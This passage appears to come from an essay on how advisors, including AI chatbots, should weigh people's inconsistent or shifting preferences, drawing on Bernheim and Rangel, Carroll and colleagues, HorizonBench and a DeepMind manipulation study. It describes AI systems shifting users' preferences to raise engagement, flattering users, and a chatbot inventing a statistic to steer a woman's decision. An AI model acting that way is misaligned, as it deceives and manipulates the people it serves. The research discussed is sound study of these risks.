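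Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding which features are ancillary by imagining that someone else makes the decision for the person. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. A random number that the person sees just before choosing affects only the act of choosing, so it is ancillary. The woman with the job offer would lose the shared home whoever decided that she should move, so the loss is part of that option. The order in which the chatbot mentions the home and the salary is ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people will sometimes draw this line differently.

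### Turning the relation into a procedure

If each way of asking produces consistent preferences, the relation requires unanimity, so one option ranks above another if it has the higher total at every weight the elicitations produce. Bernheim and Rangel compare this to requiring agreement among several selves, one for each way of asking, but they do not claim that people really have several selves.

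For the kind of arbitrary but consistent preferences that Ariely and colleagues found, they show that checking the lowest and highest weights is enough. This is also true of the job decision, because the difference between two totals changes in a straight line as *w* changes. An option that is ahead at both ends is therefore ahead everywhere in between.

An advisor could apply the rule as follows:

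1. Choose several reasonable ways of asking, before seeing any answers.
2. Work out the person's trade-off weight from each.
3. Calculate which option each weight favours.
4. Recommend an option only if it wins every time.
5. Otherwise, report the disagreement and explain what it depends on.

Suppose the woman's weight for her career is 0.35 when the chatbot infers it from a series of choices, 0.40 when she divides 100 points and 0.50 when she fills in a missing score. At first her only options are staying and moving. Staying scores higher at 0.35 and 0.40, but moving scores higher at 0.50, so the chatbot should recommend neither.

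Now suppose that her new employer would let her work remotely and part-time for a year before she moves. She scores this delayed move 7 for her career and 6 for her relationship, so its total is 7*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 + *w*:

| Way of asking | *w* | Moving now | Staying | Delayed move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series of choices | 0.35 | 5.10 | 5.95 | 6.35 |
| Dividing 100 points | 0.40 | 5.40 | 5.80 | 6.40 |
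| Filling in a missing score | 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.50 |

The delayed move scores highest all three times. It beats staying when 6 + *w* > 7 − 3*w*, which means *w* > 0.25. It beats moving now when 6 + *w* > 3 + 6*w*, which means *w* < 0.60. The advisor can recommend it for any weight between 0.25 and 0.60, even though nobody knows whether the woman would rather move now or stay.

If the delayed move scored only 6 for her career and 5 for her relationship, its total would be 5 + *w*. This compromise would beat staying only if *w* were above 0.50, and moving now only if *w* were below 0.40, so it could never beat both. The advisor also should not simply ask her to pick one of the three, because people tend to favour a middle option for being in the middle.

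The standard changes what counts as an error of reliance. Someone over-relies if she accepts advice when there is another available option that she prefers however she is asked. She under-relies if she rejects advice in favour of an option when she prefers the advised one however she is asked. If the woman had only her original two options, neither accepting nor rejecting advice to move now would be an error of reliance. If the delayed move were also available, accepting that advice would be over-reliance.

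### Leaving out mistaken answers

Leaving some situations out can make the ranking more complete, because fewer admissible situations mean fewer possible exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out situations in which a person misunderstands what she is choosing between. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. A visitor who steps in front of a car this way thinks the road is clear, so her choice doesn't show that she wants to be hit.

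Such a mistake is about what a person takes her options to be, not what she wants, and the evidence for it has to come from something other than the choice itself. She might say that she overlooked something, or fail a simple test of the facts. Bernheim and Rangel also imagine a man who chooses differently when part of the information is written instead of spoken. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, his choice after hearing all the information is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice made in such a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones.

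Suppose the woman filled in the missing score while wrongly believing that her partner had agreed to follow her within a few months. That belief made moving look better than it was, so she set a higher score for staying to match it, which raised her calculated *w* to 0.50. If the advisor discards that answer, the remaining weights of 0.35 and 0.40 both favour staying over moving now, which settles the comparison between her original options.

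The majority answer depends on how many versions of each question the advisor includes, and an unusual way of asking may be the one that people understand best. These are reasons not to settle the remaining disagreements by majority, even though two of the woman's three original answers favour staying. Bernheim and Rangel are also cautious about relying only on the simplest questions, because choices between two options at a time can be circular even when the person has no trouble choosing from all the options together.

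The advisor might instead ask the woman which of her answers she trusts most, but her reply could also depend on how the question is asked. If it does, the advisor has to ask which reply she trusts, and Bernheim and Rangel see "no logical stopping point" to this series.

### Does error-free reasoning lead to one answer?

Discarding mistakes is uncontroversial when the mistake is about traffic. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who apply the idea much more widely. *Preference purification* means treating a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences she would have had without them. They describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar, because it removes from the data choices that people made when their reasoning was impaired.

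In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would reveal the right price, as a defender of purification might say. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which one a cafeteria displays prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. If nothing determines how much the enjoyment should count against the health, his reasoning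 does not favour either option. He still feels drawn to whichever is displayed prominently, and would break no rule of reasoning by taking it.

So even someone who reasons perfectly might choose differently when the display changes. SuperReasoner could make up a fixed ranking to be consistent, but it would be odd to say that this ranking had been Joe's all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes the inner rational agent that Sugden also rejects in Thomas's case.

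The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work they had criticised, replied in the same journal with *On the Econ within* (2016). He divides their critique into three claims and questions each: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what these preferences are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. He also describes a Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, we can infer that this Joe prefers fruit without supposing that he has an inner agent.

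Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in a reply also called *On the Econ within* (2016). Their Joe cares about his health but also about small pleasures, and thinks life should have some room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which setting shows his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked. Bernheim and Rangel found the same difficulty with choices between choices, although the two groups disagree about purification.

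Later replies try to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner agent. But coherence alone would not tell the woman which weight is hers, since a perfectly consistent person could have a *w* of either 0.35 or 0.50.

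Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, proposes that economists rethink why they should respect people's choices. Thoma argues that if they do, Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the criticism, and there is less reason to adopt Sugden's more radical alternative. Sugden would judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without referring to preferences. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, also answers Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of Sugden's alternative.

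The critique is strong against an advisor who claims to have found the woman's true weight, but weaker against unanimity, because Bernheim and Rangel do not assume that people have true preferences. An advisor can also correct a factual misunderstanding without assuming true preferences. Infante and colleagues accept one such case, in which households choose an energy tariff that costs more for an identical product.

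The difficult cases concern attention. Bernheim and Rangel consider a situation suspect if a person attends to only a small part of the available options. If the woman never notices that she could delay the move, she has clearly misunderstood her choice. But she may know about every option and think more about her career than about her partner. Infante and colleagues say nothing is gained by calling one distribution of attention correct and the others mistaken. An advisor following this standard should therefore discard answers that depend on a false belief or an overlooked option, and keep those that differ only in emphasis.

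Sometimes someone has to decide despite the conflict, as when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor adjust the answers to fit a single consistent model, which they call *regularisation*, as long as nobody claims the patient secretly had the resulting preferences. A chatbot could likewise average the woman's three weights to get about 0.42, which favours staying over moving now. But unlike the patient, she can look at her conflicting answers and decide for herself.

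### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Sunstein and Sugden have the same disagreement in their exchange about whether nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". The exchange began when Sugden (2016) argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein give that phrase two meanings.

When Thaler and Sunstein appeal to a person's own judgment, they sometimes mean a judgment the person actually makes. At a dinner party, Thaler noticed that his guests were spoiling their appetites with cashew nuts, so he took the bowl to the kitchen. They thanked him, because they had wanted to stop and found it hard. At other times, Thaler and Sunstein mean the judgment a person would make if he reasoned without error. Sugden's example is Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes it is sensible. Experts may know the diet is bad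 for his heart, but Bill does not think he is making a mistake, so they cannot claim that he wants a nudge. According to Sugden, the first meaning respects people's judgments but covers few cases, while the second covers many by replacing their judgments with those of experts.

Sunstein replied that uncontroversial cases, like the text messages that remind Luke to take his medication, are common. He compared such nudges to satellite navigation, which helps a driver reach a destination she has already chosen. He also said the phrase was meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge of paternalism, since he and Thaler openly accept a mild form of it.

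A default can create the same difficulty as the doctor's advice did for Thomas. In Sunstein's example, Mary prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with better cover. Sunstein suggests inquiring directly into welfare, or finding out what informed people select when they have to choose actively. Their choices may be useful evidence, but mostly about other people. Even if 70 per cent of them took the expensive plan, the cheap one could still be better for Mary.

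In his reply, Sugden objects to describing nudges as changes from an earlier preference to a later one. He thinks a person can have the same dispositions throughout and that the nudge changes the context in which she acts on them. There must then be some way to choose between the judgments Mary makes in different contexts, and Sugden argues that this is why Thaler and Sunstein need hidden preferences, despite the problems with them.

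Requiring agreement across contexts avoids that need, but it may not give a unique answer. The driver wants the same destination however someone asks, so the navigation device passes. For Mary, the standard ranks neither plan above the other. Sunstein wants more than this from the criterion, though the standard would still rule out a plan that was worse for her under both defaults.

### When the answers disagree

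An advisor that requires its advice to hold across several ways of asking may often be unable to recommend anything, and this becomes more likely the more ways it tries. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each way of asking the woman has a 70 per cent chance of favouring moving over staying, independently of the others. Two answers will agree 58 per cent of the time, three will agree 37 per cent of the time, and five only 17 per cent.

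Some of this disagreement could come from careless answers, even if she has a settled weight. Unanimity treats a slip on one form like a real conflict. An advisor could distinguish the two by repeating each question on different days. The way of asking is probably responsible if each question keeps producing its own steady answer, but her answers are unreliable if they vary a lot for the same question. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their standard approaches the ordinary one as inconsistencies become small, but they acknowledge that it can be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict badly.

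The test can still be useful when no option wins at every weight. Suppose the woman's weight on her career, *w*, ranges from 0.20 to 0.70. At 0.20, the delayed move scores 6.2 and staying scores 6.4. At 0.70, the delayed move scores 6.7 and moving now scores 7.2. If she is also considering a weekly commute that scores 5 for her career and 4 for her relationship, its total is 4 + *w*, which is always two points below the delayed move. The advisor can rule out the commute and tell her that the rest depends on how much her career counts, which is more informative than a confident recommendation from a single questionnaire.

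But if the offer expires on Friday and the chatbot only reports a disagreement, she may stay where she is by default. Carroll and colleagues found that a similar rule for AI systems always permits inaction, which is not necessarily harmless. An advisor that recommends nothing should therefore say when the offer expires and what will happen if she does not reply.

### Who chooses the questions

The standard requires agreement across every reasonable way of asking, and somebody has to decide which ways are reasonable. With only the original two options, the missing-score question alone favours moving now, while the other two questions alone favour staying. A company could make its chatbot seem more decisive by dropping the questions that tend to produce conflicting answers.

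Bernheim and Rangel recommend marking disputed situations as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes when they are left in. A chatbot could show the woman the results with and without an answer it doubts, and explain why it doubts that answer. Its reason, such as her false belief about her partner's plans, should not depend on which option the answer favours.

Manzini and Mariotti argue in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* for interpreting inconsistent choices with a model of how people make them. For instance, if straight choices exaggerate whatever matters most to a person, a model could correct for this and rank more options, leaving fewer cases without an answer. But the designer would have to assume that some other task, such as matching, measures more accurately how much weight she gives it.

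A varied list of questions also fails if the advisor has influenced all the answers. Suppose the chatbot spends an evening praising the woman's career prospects before it asks how much weight she gives her career, and this raises her answers from 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. Moving now beats staying at all three new weights, though at 0.45 only by 5.70 to 5.65. The delayed move no longer wins every time, because it ties with moving now at 0.60. Her original answers gave conflicting results on whether to move now or stay, and that conflict has disappeared although she has learned nothing new about either option.

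Asking more questions in the same conversation would not reveal the slant, and another company's chatbot might share it. The advisor needs at least one answer that the conversation has not influenced. If the woman had given her career a weight of 0.40 on a form she filled in without the chatbot, adding that answer to the other three would again leave moving now and staying unranked.

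## From which point in time to read a person's values

If all the answers that the woman with the job offer gives after opening the chatbot are slanted the same way, an answer she gave beforehand can reveal the slant. This suggests another kind of standard, based on when her values are read rather than how many ways she is asked about them. The options are the before-advice, after-advice and no-advice values distinguished earlier, and the same advice can fit one of these and conflict with another.

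### Preferences as something the system acts on

Carroll and colleagues compare these readings and several others in one formal model. AI training usually treats a person's preferences as a fixed scoring rule, so that only the world changes. In their model, a situation consists of the state of the world, *s*, and the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Any action by the system can change both. A chatbot changes *s* when it sends an email, and *θ* when it spends an evening praising the woman's career prospects.

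Let *R*(*θ*, *t*) be the score that someone in cognitive state *θ* would give to what happens at step *t*. The system's total is then

*R*(*θ*, 1) + *R*(*θ*, 2) + … + *R*(*θ*, *H*),

where *H* is the number of steps. The formula leaves open which *θ* to use, and the same behaviour can earn a high total with one and a low total with another. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which differ mainly in how they fill this gap:

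| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in her early views |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
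| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, with no planning ahead | Can still influence her, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All the preferences she could come to have | May permit nothing beyond doing nothing |

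The privileged objective uses the preferences that the woman would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, whatever the date. It still raises the question of timing, because the designer has to decide what counts as thinking clearly. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could raise it to £200. The extra £60 would bring him more happiness in retirement than it does now, but he cares much less about his retired self than about his present one. An ideal version of him would welcome a push towards the higher payment if caring less is a mistake, but not if it is a legitimate preference. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is, and the designer cannot settle it from the man's answers.

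### The values she started with

Values recorded before the advice are the easiest to protect from the advisor's influence. The woman can fill in a form before she opens the chatbot, preferably on more than one day and with more than one kind of question, and nobody changes the record afterwards. This way, an advisor gets no credit for a preference it has produced. The chatbot that raises her *w* from 0.40 to 0.50 has given bad advice by this standard, even if she is pleased with it. The standard doesn't specify how long before the advice she should fill in the form, which matters because her weights may already have shifted towards one option while she was thinking alone.

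The worst case is *lock-in*, in which the system holds a person to views she would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the start. If he approved of some unhealthy habits of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to start questioning them. Bob, their conspiracy theorist, is a more extreme case. If the system first learns his preferences when he already believes the theories, and he later happens to lose interest, it can best satisfy those initial preferences by winning him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because while Bob still believes the theories, he will ask for more of the same.

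A system that ignores all later preferences can still change them as a side effect of satisfying the initial ones. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into writing poetry and keep him writing, although he would by then score every further step at −10.

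The fairer test described earlier applies a person's old weights to new facts. That would help Charlie if he was only misinformed, but not if he had never thought about what matters to him. A patient who rates her priorities on the day of her diagnosis may not have thought about them before either, and holding her to those ratings would protect very little. Relying on a person's values from before the advice is much safer if they had settled the trade-off long before asking anyone.

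### The values she ends up with

Measuring a person's values after the advice requires only a question at the end of the conversation, when many companies already collect ratings. But judging advice by these values rules out very little, because advice that fully persuades the person always passes. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the final objective is much worse than the real-time one. Under the real-time objective, each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, and converting him is worthwhile only from the third step. Under the final objective, only his final preferences count, so a single exposure to the theories is enough, because the converted Bob gives it 100 points in retrospect. They consider the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings similar to the final objective, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

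A designer could try to limit such influence by restricting how many steps ahead the system plans. With a short horizon, a system cannot learn slow methods of persuasion, and it has little time to benefit from them. Carroll and colleagues prove a supporting result for a simple case in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the best long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best one without it, a system using the real-time objective will cause the switch whenever its horizon is long enough.

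But a short horizon rewards clickbait, which gets a click now and makes people trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it every time, while one with a longer horizon will account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people, so the designer has to know which kind of influence is the greater danger in a particular product.

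Another possibility is to wait before asking. If the woman rates her priorities a month after the conversation, a passing enthusiasm may have faded, as the coherence shifts described earlier seem to. But she may have moved by then, and living in the new city could change her priorities more than the chatbot did.

### The values she would have had anyway

No-advice values avoid lock-in, because people's preferences change even without an advisor and this reading follows those changes. They also give the clearest meaning to "influence". Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone's preferences if, on average over possible futures, those preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

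The difficulty is to find out what would have happened. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate it for the systems that pick videos or news items:

1. Collect records of what a system showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's current preferences from that history, and check it by how well it predicts the next choice.
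3. Use the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under a different system.
4. Compare this with how they would develop if the items came up at random, which stands in for having no system at all.

Ideally, the comparison in the last step would be with someone who could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so random items serve as a substitute.

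They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew because they had programmed them. One system learned to maximise engagement over the long run. Another learned from an objective that gave equal weight to engagement as judged by users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random items. The scores below are totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

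| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The columns show how much the choice of reading matters. The engagement-only system looks excellent by the preferences users have after it has changed them, but worthless by the preferences they started with or would otherwise have developed. The combined objective loses about 30 per cent of engagement but does well on all the readings.

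These results show that the method can work in simulation, but they don't show that it would work on people. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed that they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. Their model's estimates were also least accurate for the manipulative system, where accuracy mattered most. That system was trained only for engagement, on histories simulated by the model, and the model estimated its combined score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. For the system trained on the combined objective, the estimated and true scores were almost the same. The model still ranked the systems correctly.

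Random items are not a neutral baseline either, because in the simulation they also moved users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-only system. An equivalent baseline is even harder to define for a chatbot that gives advice. A company that compares its chatbot with another activity has to choose that activity, and the woman might end up with a different *w* after thinking alone than after asking her sister.

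The values a person would have had without advice would not be a safe guide even if the system knew them perfectly. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without any intervention, so a system that follows his natural preferences still pushes him into a life he will hate. Under this reading, a teacher or therapist also gets no credit for helping someone want better things than she otherwise would have. The constrained version, which forbids the system to alter how preferences develop at all, avoids this outcome for Derek only because the system does nothing in most of the paper's examples.

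### Improvement on every reading

Since each reading has a bad case, Carroll and colleagues also consider requiring agreement among all of them. They call a way of behaving *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state *θ* the person could reach,

expected total by *θ* with the system ≥ expected total by *θ* if the system does nothing.

Doing nothing always meets this condition, even if the person badly needs help, because both sides are then the same number. Passing therefore shows only that the system has left things no worse than they would be without it. To avoid needless inaction, they add that the system should not choose an acceptable course if another is at least as good by every *θ* and better by some.

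Suppose the woman will stay where she is if the chatbot says nothing. Moving now scores 0.4 points less than staying when *w* is 0.40 and 0.5 points more when *w* is 0.50. Because it does worse than staying on one of the two readings, the chatbot is not allowed to recommend it. The delayed move, after a year of remote work, beats staying on both readings, by 0.6 points at 0.40 and 1.0 at 0.50, so saying nothing is no longer good enough.

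However, the condition covers every state she could reach, not only the ones she has been in. The delayed move beats staying only if *w* is above 0.25. If a very persuasive chatbot could lower her *w* to 0.20, the delayed move would fail the condition, even if no chatbot ever tried. The more a system could change people, the fewer recommendations this standard allows it to make. This caution is sensible for a system nobody can supervise, but it would also keep an honest advisor from making recommendations because of influence it could have used but didn't.

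If only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count. They conclude that designers must either accept a good deal of inaction or make contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable.

### Decisions that change the person who makes them

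Some decisions themselves change people's values, no matter who recommended them. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like until they have it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. Parenthood, Paul's example from earlier, is usually both.

In a 2019 paper that Pettigrew discusses, Paul and Sunstein applied this to Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, in which people judge afterwards whether they are better off. Pettigrew describes a man who prefers to stay childless because he values his friendships, his volunteering and the money he can give away. He knows from talking to parents that if he adopted a child, he would love the child and prefer that life. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterwards, but he would be just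 as content if nobody had nudged him. The nudge passes the test, although he did not have the aim it served until the nudge gave it to him.

Moving to another city is a milder case. There is evidence that emigrants come to share some of the values of their new country, and a demanding job among ambitious colleagues might have a similar effect. Suppose the woman's *w* is 0.40 now, would rise to 0.60 after a year in the new job, and would fall to 0.30 after another year at home. She would score moving at 6.6 and staying at 5.2 if she moved, but moving at 4.8 and staying at 6.1 if she stayed. She would therefore approve of whichever decision she had made, even if no chatbot had influenced her.

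An obvious remedy is to ask people both before and after, which gives the right result in the adoption case. It also works for another of Pettigrew's cases, based on an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would love whichever child she had and would not wish to exchange that child for another, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did. That later gladness is a poor reason not to wait, and asking her beforehand correctly rules out conceiving now, because she currently prefers to wait.

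Pettigrew does not think that asking at both times solves the problem. One obvious drawback is that any change a person does not already want will fail the test, however good her life would be afterwards. This brings back lock-in for the decisions that might change her most. In their later paper, Paul and Sunstein suggest that some direct measure of welfare might settle such cases, but they acknowledge that the two lives may be hard to compare.

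Paul proposes that someone who cannot know what parenthood would be like ask instead whether she wants to find out, and to become whoever she would then be. A chatbot could ask the woman whether she wants to become a person for whom work matters more. Her answer would be a preference about changing, which she can have before she changes. But it may depend on the wording of the question as much as *w* does.

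Pettigrew's alternative draws on his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, in which a person gives some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. The value of an option is a weighted sum,

*V* = *a* × past score + *b* × present score + *c* × future score,

where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and the future score comes from the self that this option would produce. If the woman ignores her past and splits the weight equally between present and future, moving gets the average of 5.4 and 6.6, which is 6.0. Staying gets the average of 5.8 and 6.1, which is 5.95. Moving is just ahead.

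Suppose that *w* was 0.30 a few years ago, and that she gives this past self a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. Moving gets 5.76 and staying gets 5.98, so the weighted sum favors staying. It gives an answer where "she would be happy either way" did not, without giving any one self all the authority. But it replaces one trade-off weight with several. The woman has probably never decided how much her future self should count, and an advisor that asks her may produce the answer, as it produced *w*. If her present self sets the weights, an advisor that has already influenced that self can influence the weights too. The sum also assumes that a point means the same to each self, which is difficult to check.

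### An advisor that questions sudden changes

In conversation, the question of timing comes up whenever someone takes back an earlier instruction. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. An advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values a person began with, which ignores real changes of mind. It can also "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now professes, but then it gives in to every lapse.

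Lang imagines an advisor with two models of its user, one of the person as she is and one of the person she wants to be. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between them. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian that she wanted to give up meat, and she replies that she has no such aim. The model may have been wrong about her, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be denying it because it has become hard to live by. If she says she never cared about this, the model was probably wrong, and if she says she no longer cares, she has probably changed, though she could say either as an excuse.

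His answer is *co-reasoning*, in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. The advisor asks what has changed, what she was thinking when she rejected the advice, and whether she has met similar demands before. She must explain an abrupt, important change with no apparent cause much more fully than a small one with an obvious cause. She has to defend only the claim that her new values are hers, not the values themselves. The advisor cannot overrule her decision, but it can decline to update its model until she has made her case. Signs of inner conflict, such as a feeling of having betrayed herself, count as evidence of a lapse, though Lang accepts that they can mislead. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery even though he was right to help.

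This would detect the change in the job example. If the woman's *w* was 0.40 on Monday and is 0.50 on Tuesday, the advisor would ask what happened in between. If she can point only to her evening conversation with the advisor, they both learn that the conversation itself may have changed her *w*. Neither a fixed record nor a rating at the end of the conversation would have prompted that question.

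But co-reasoning does not escape the Anchoring Problem. When the discussion is inconclusive, Lang would have the advisor leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence, which makes those models the anchor by default. Slow influence could also pass unnoticed. If the advisor raises her *w* by 0.01 a week, it will reach 0.50 in ten weeks without an abrupt change, and she may meet less resistance than someone whose priorities changed overnight because her mother fell ill. Comparing her answers with the oldest record as well as the latest would help, but someone would have to decide how much the oldest record should count.

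Asking for reasons can also create the commitment it is meant to test. The political experiments on choice blindness suggest that a woman who has to explain why her career now matters more may talk herself into believing that it does. Lang calls a related danger the interference problem. A person may accept a false description of herself from an advisor she considers cleverer than she is, and then grow to fit it. He replies that advertisers, friends and family already influence people, and that an advisor can be restrained unless its user chooses otherwise. His reply shows that the danger is familiar, but does not explain how the advisor could detect it.

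His three explanations also omit the most important possibility here, which is that the woman may have had no settled weight on either Monday or Tuesday. In that case, the model was not wrong, she has not changed and she is not making excuses. Lang allows that some choices leave a person to decide for herself, but in those cases the advisor has no earlier value to protect, and its request for justification only makes one of two unsettled answers harder to give. Kanwal and Tran would stop looking for the right moment and instead judge how preferences change, for example by whether the process leaves people better informed and free from manipulation.

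### Telling an old preference from a current one

All these standards require an advisor who can distinguish what a person wants now from what she wanted earlier. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. When an event in a user's life changes some of her preferences, she mentions the event but does not say what she now prefers, though later conversations sometimes show it. In one example, a restaurant owner who found stories comforting after a break-up comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The model has to choose which of five replies suits the user, and when a preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the old preference.

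The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent right, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores that low are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. This excess appeared in all 25 models but was small. Accuracy was also only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most errors had a cause other than the change in preference.

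Newer models did not clearly solve the problem. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5 per cent right and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 per cent. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Tools that search the history for relevant passages made the older models less accurate, probably because users who discuss a new job or a diagnosis do not mention the preference that the job or diagnosis has changed.

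An assistant with a long memory may therefore rely on an old reading of someone's values, even though nobody chose that standard. If the woman told it two years ago that her career came first, and has since mentioned only that she and her partner bought a flat, it may still advise her as if her career came first. The simplest remedy is to ask her, and the effect of the added sentence suggests that this would often work for matters like the style of a reply. But if she has not settled a trade-off, asking her about it could help create the preference she reports.

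To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before an experience they had planned and again about two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That is a large change for two weeks, but some of it may be ordinary inconsistency, because the figure includes changes that would have happened anyway.

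Unlike these participants, each simulated user has a definite current preference at every moment, because the program that generated the conversations assigned one. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a model finds an existing preference, but not whether it would recognise that a person has yet to form one.

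## Judging how the advisor influenced the choice

If a person has not yet formed a preference, an advisor cannot find it by looking at an earlier or a later date. Several philosophers and AI researchers would therefore judge how the advisor influenced her, instead of comparing the advice with her values. Their work suggests six standards:

1. The advisor does not manipulate her or steer her in secret.
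2. It discloses its own slant.
3. She weighs the reasons and could have rejected the advice.
4. She endorses the choice later.
5. Her options stay open.
6. The advisor keeps to the norms of its role.

The woman with the job offer got opposite advice from two chatbots, and both passed the value-consistency test when it was applied to her values after the advice. One urged her to move and raised *w*, the weight she gives her career, from 0.40 to 0.50. The other urged her to stay and left *w* at 0.40. To apply the six standards, we also need to know how each one gave its advice.

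Suppose the pro-move chatbot tells her at the start that it tends to favour careers. It spends the evening discussing her career prospects, uses only accurate facts, answers her objections and urges her to accept at once. The pro-stay chatbot never mentions its leanings and invents a statistic that four in five couples separate after such a move. But it also suggests she ask the company about delaying the move before she declines.

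### Manipulation and hidden steering

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by how each works. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her reasoning, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Manipulation is a *process harm* even if it fails, and it leads to an *outcome harm* only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her.

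The chatbot's invented figure about couples is a process harm because it was an attempt to mislead the woman. It may have made no difference to her decision, since she already favoured staying by 5.8 to 5.4.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the two harms separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read information cards. The model always had a hidden goal. For some participants, the researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. They tallied its manipulative cues as a sign of process harm. As a stand-in for outcome harm, they recorded whether participants changed their beliefs and would act on them,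 including with money.

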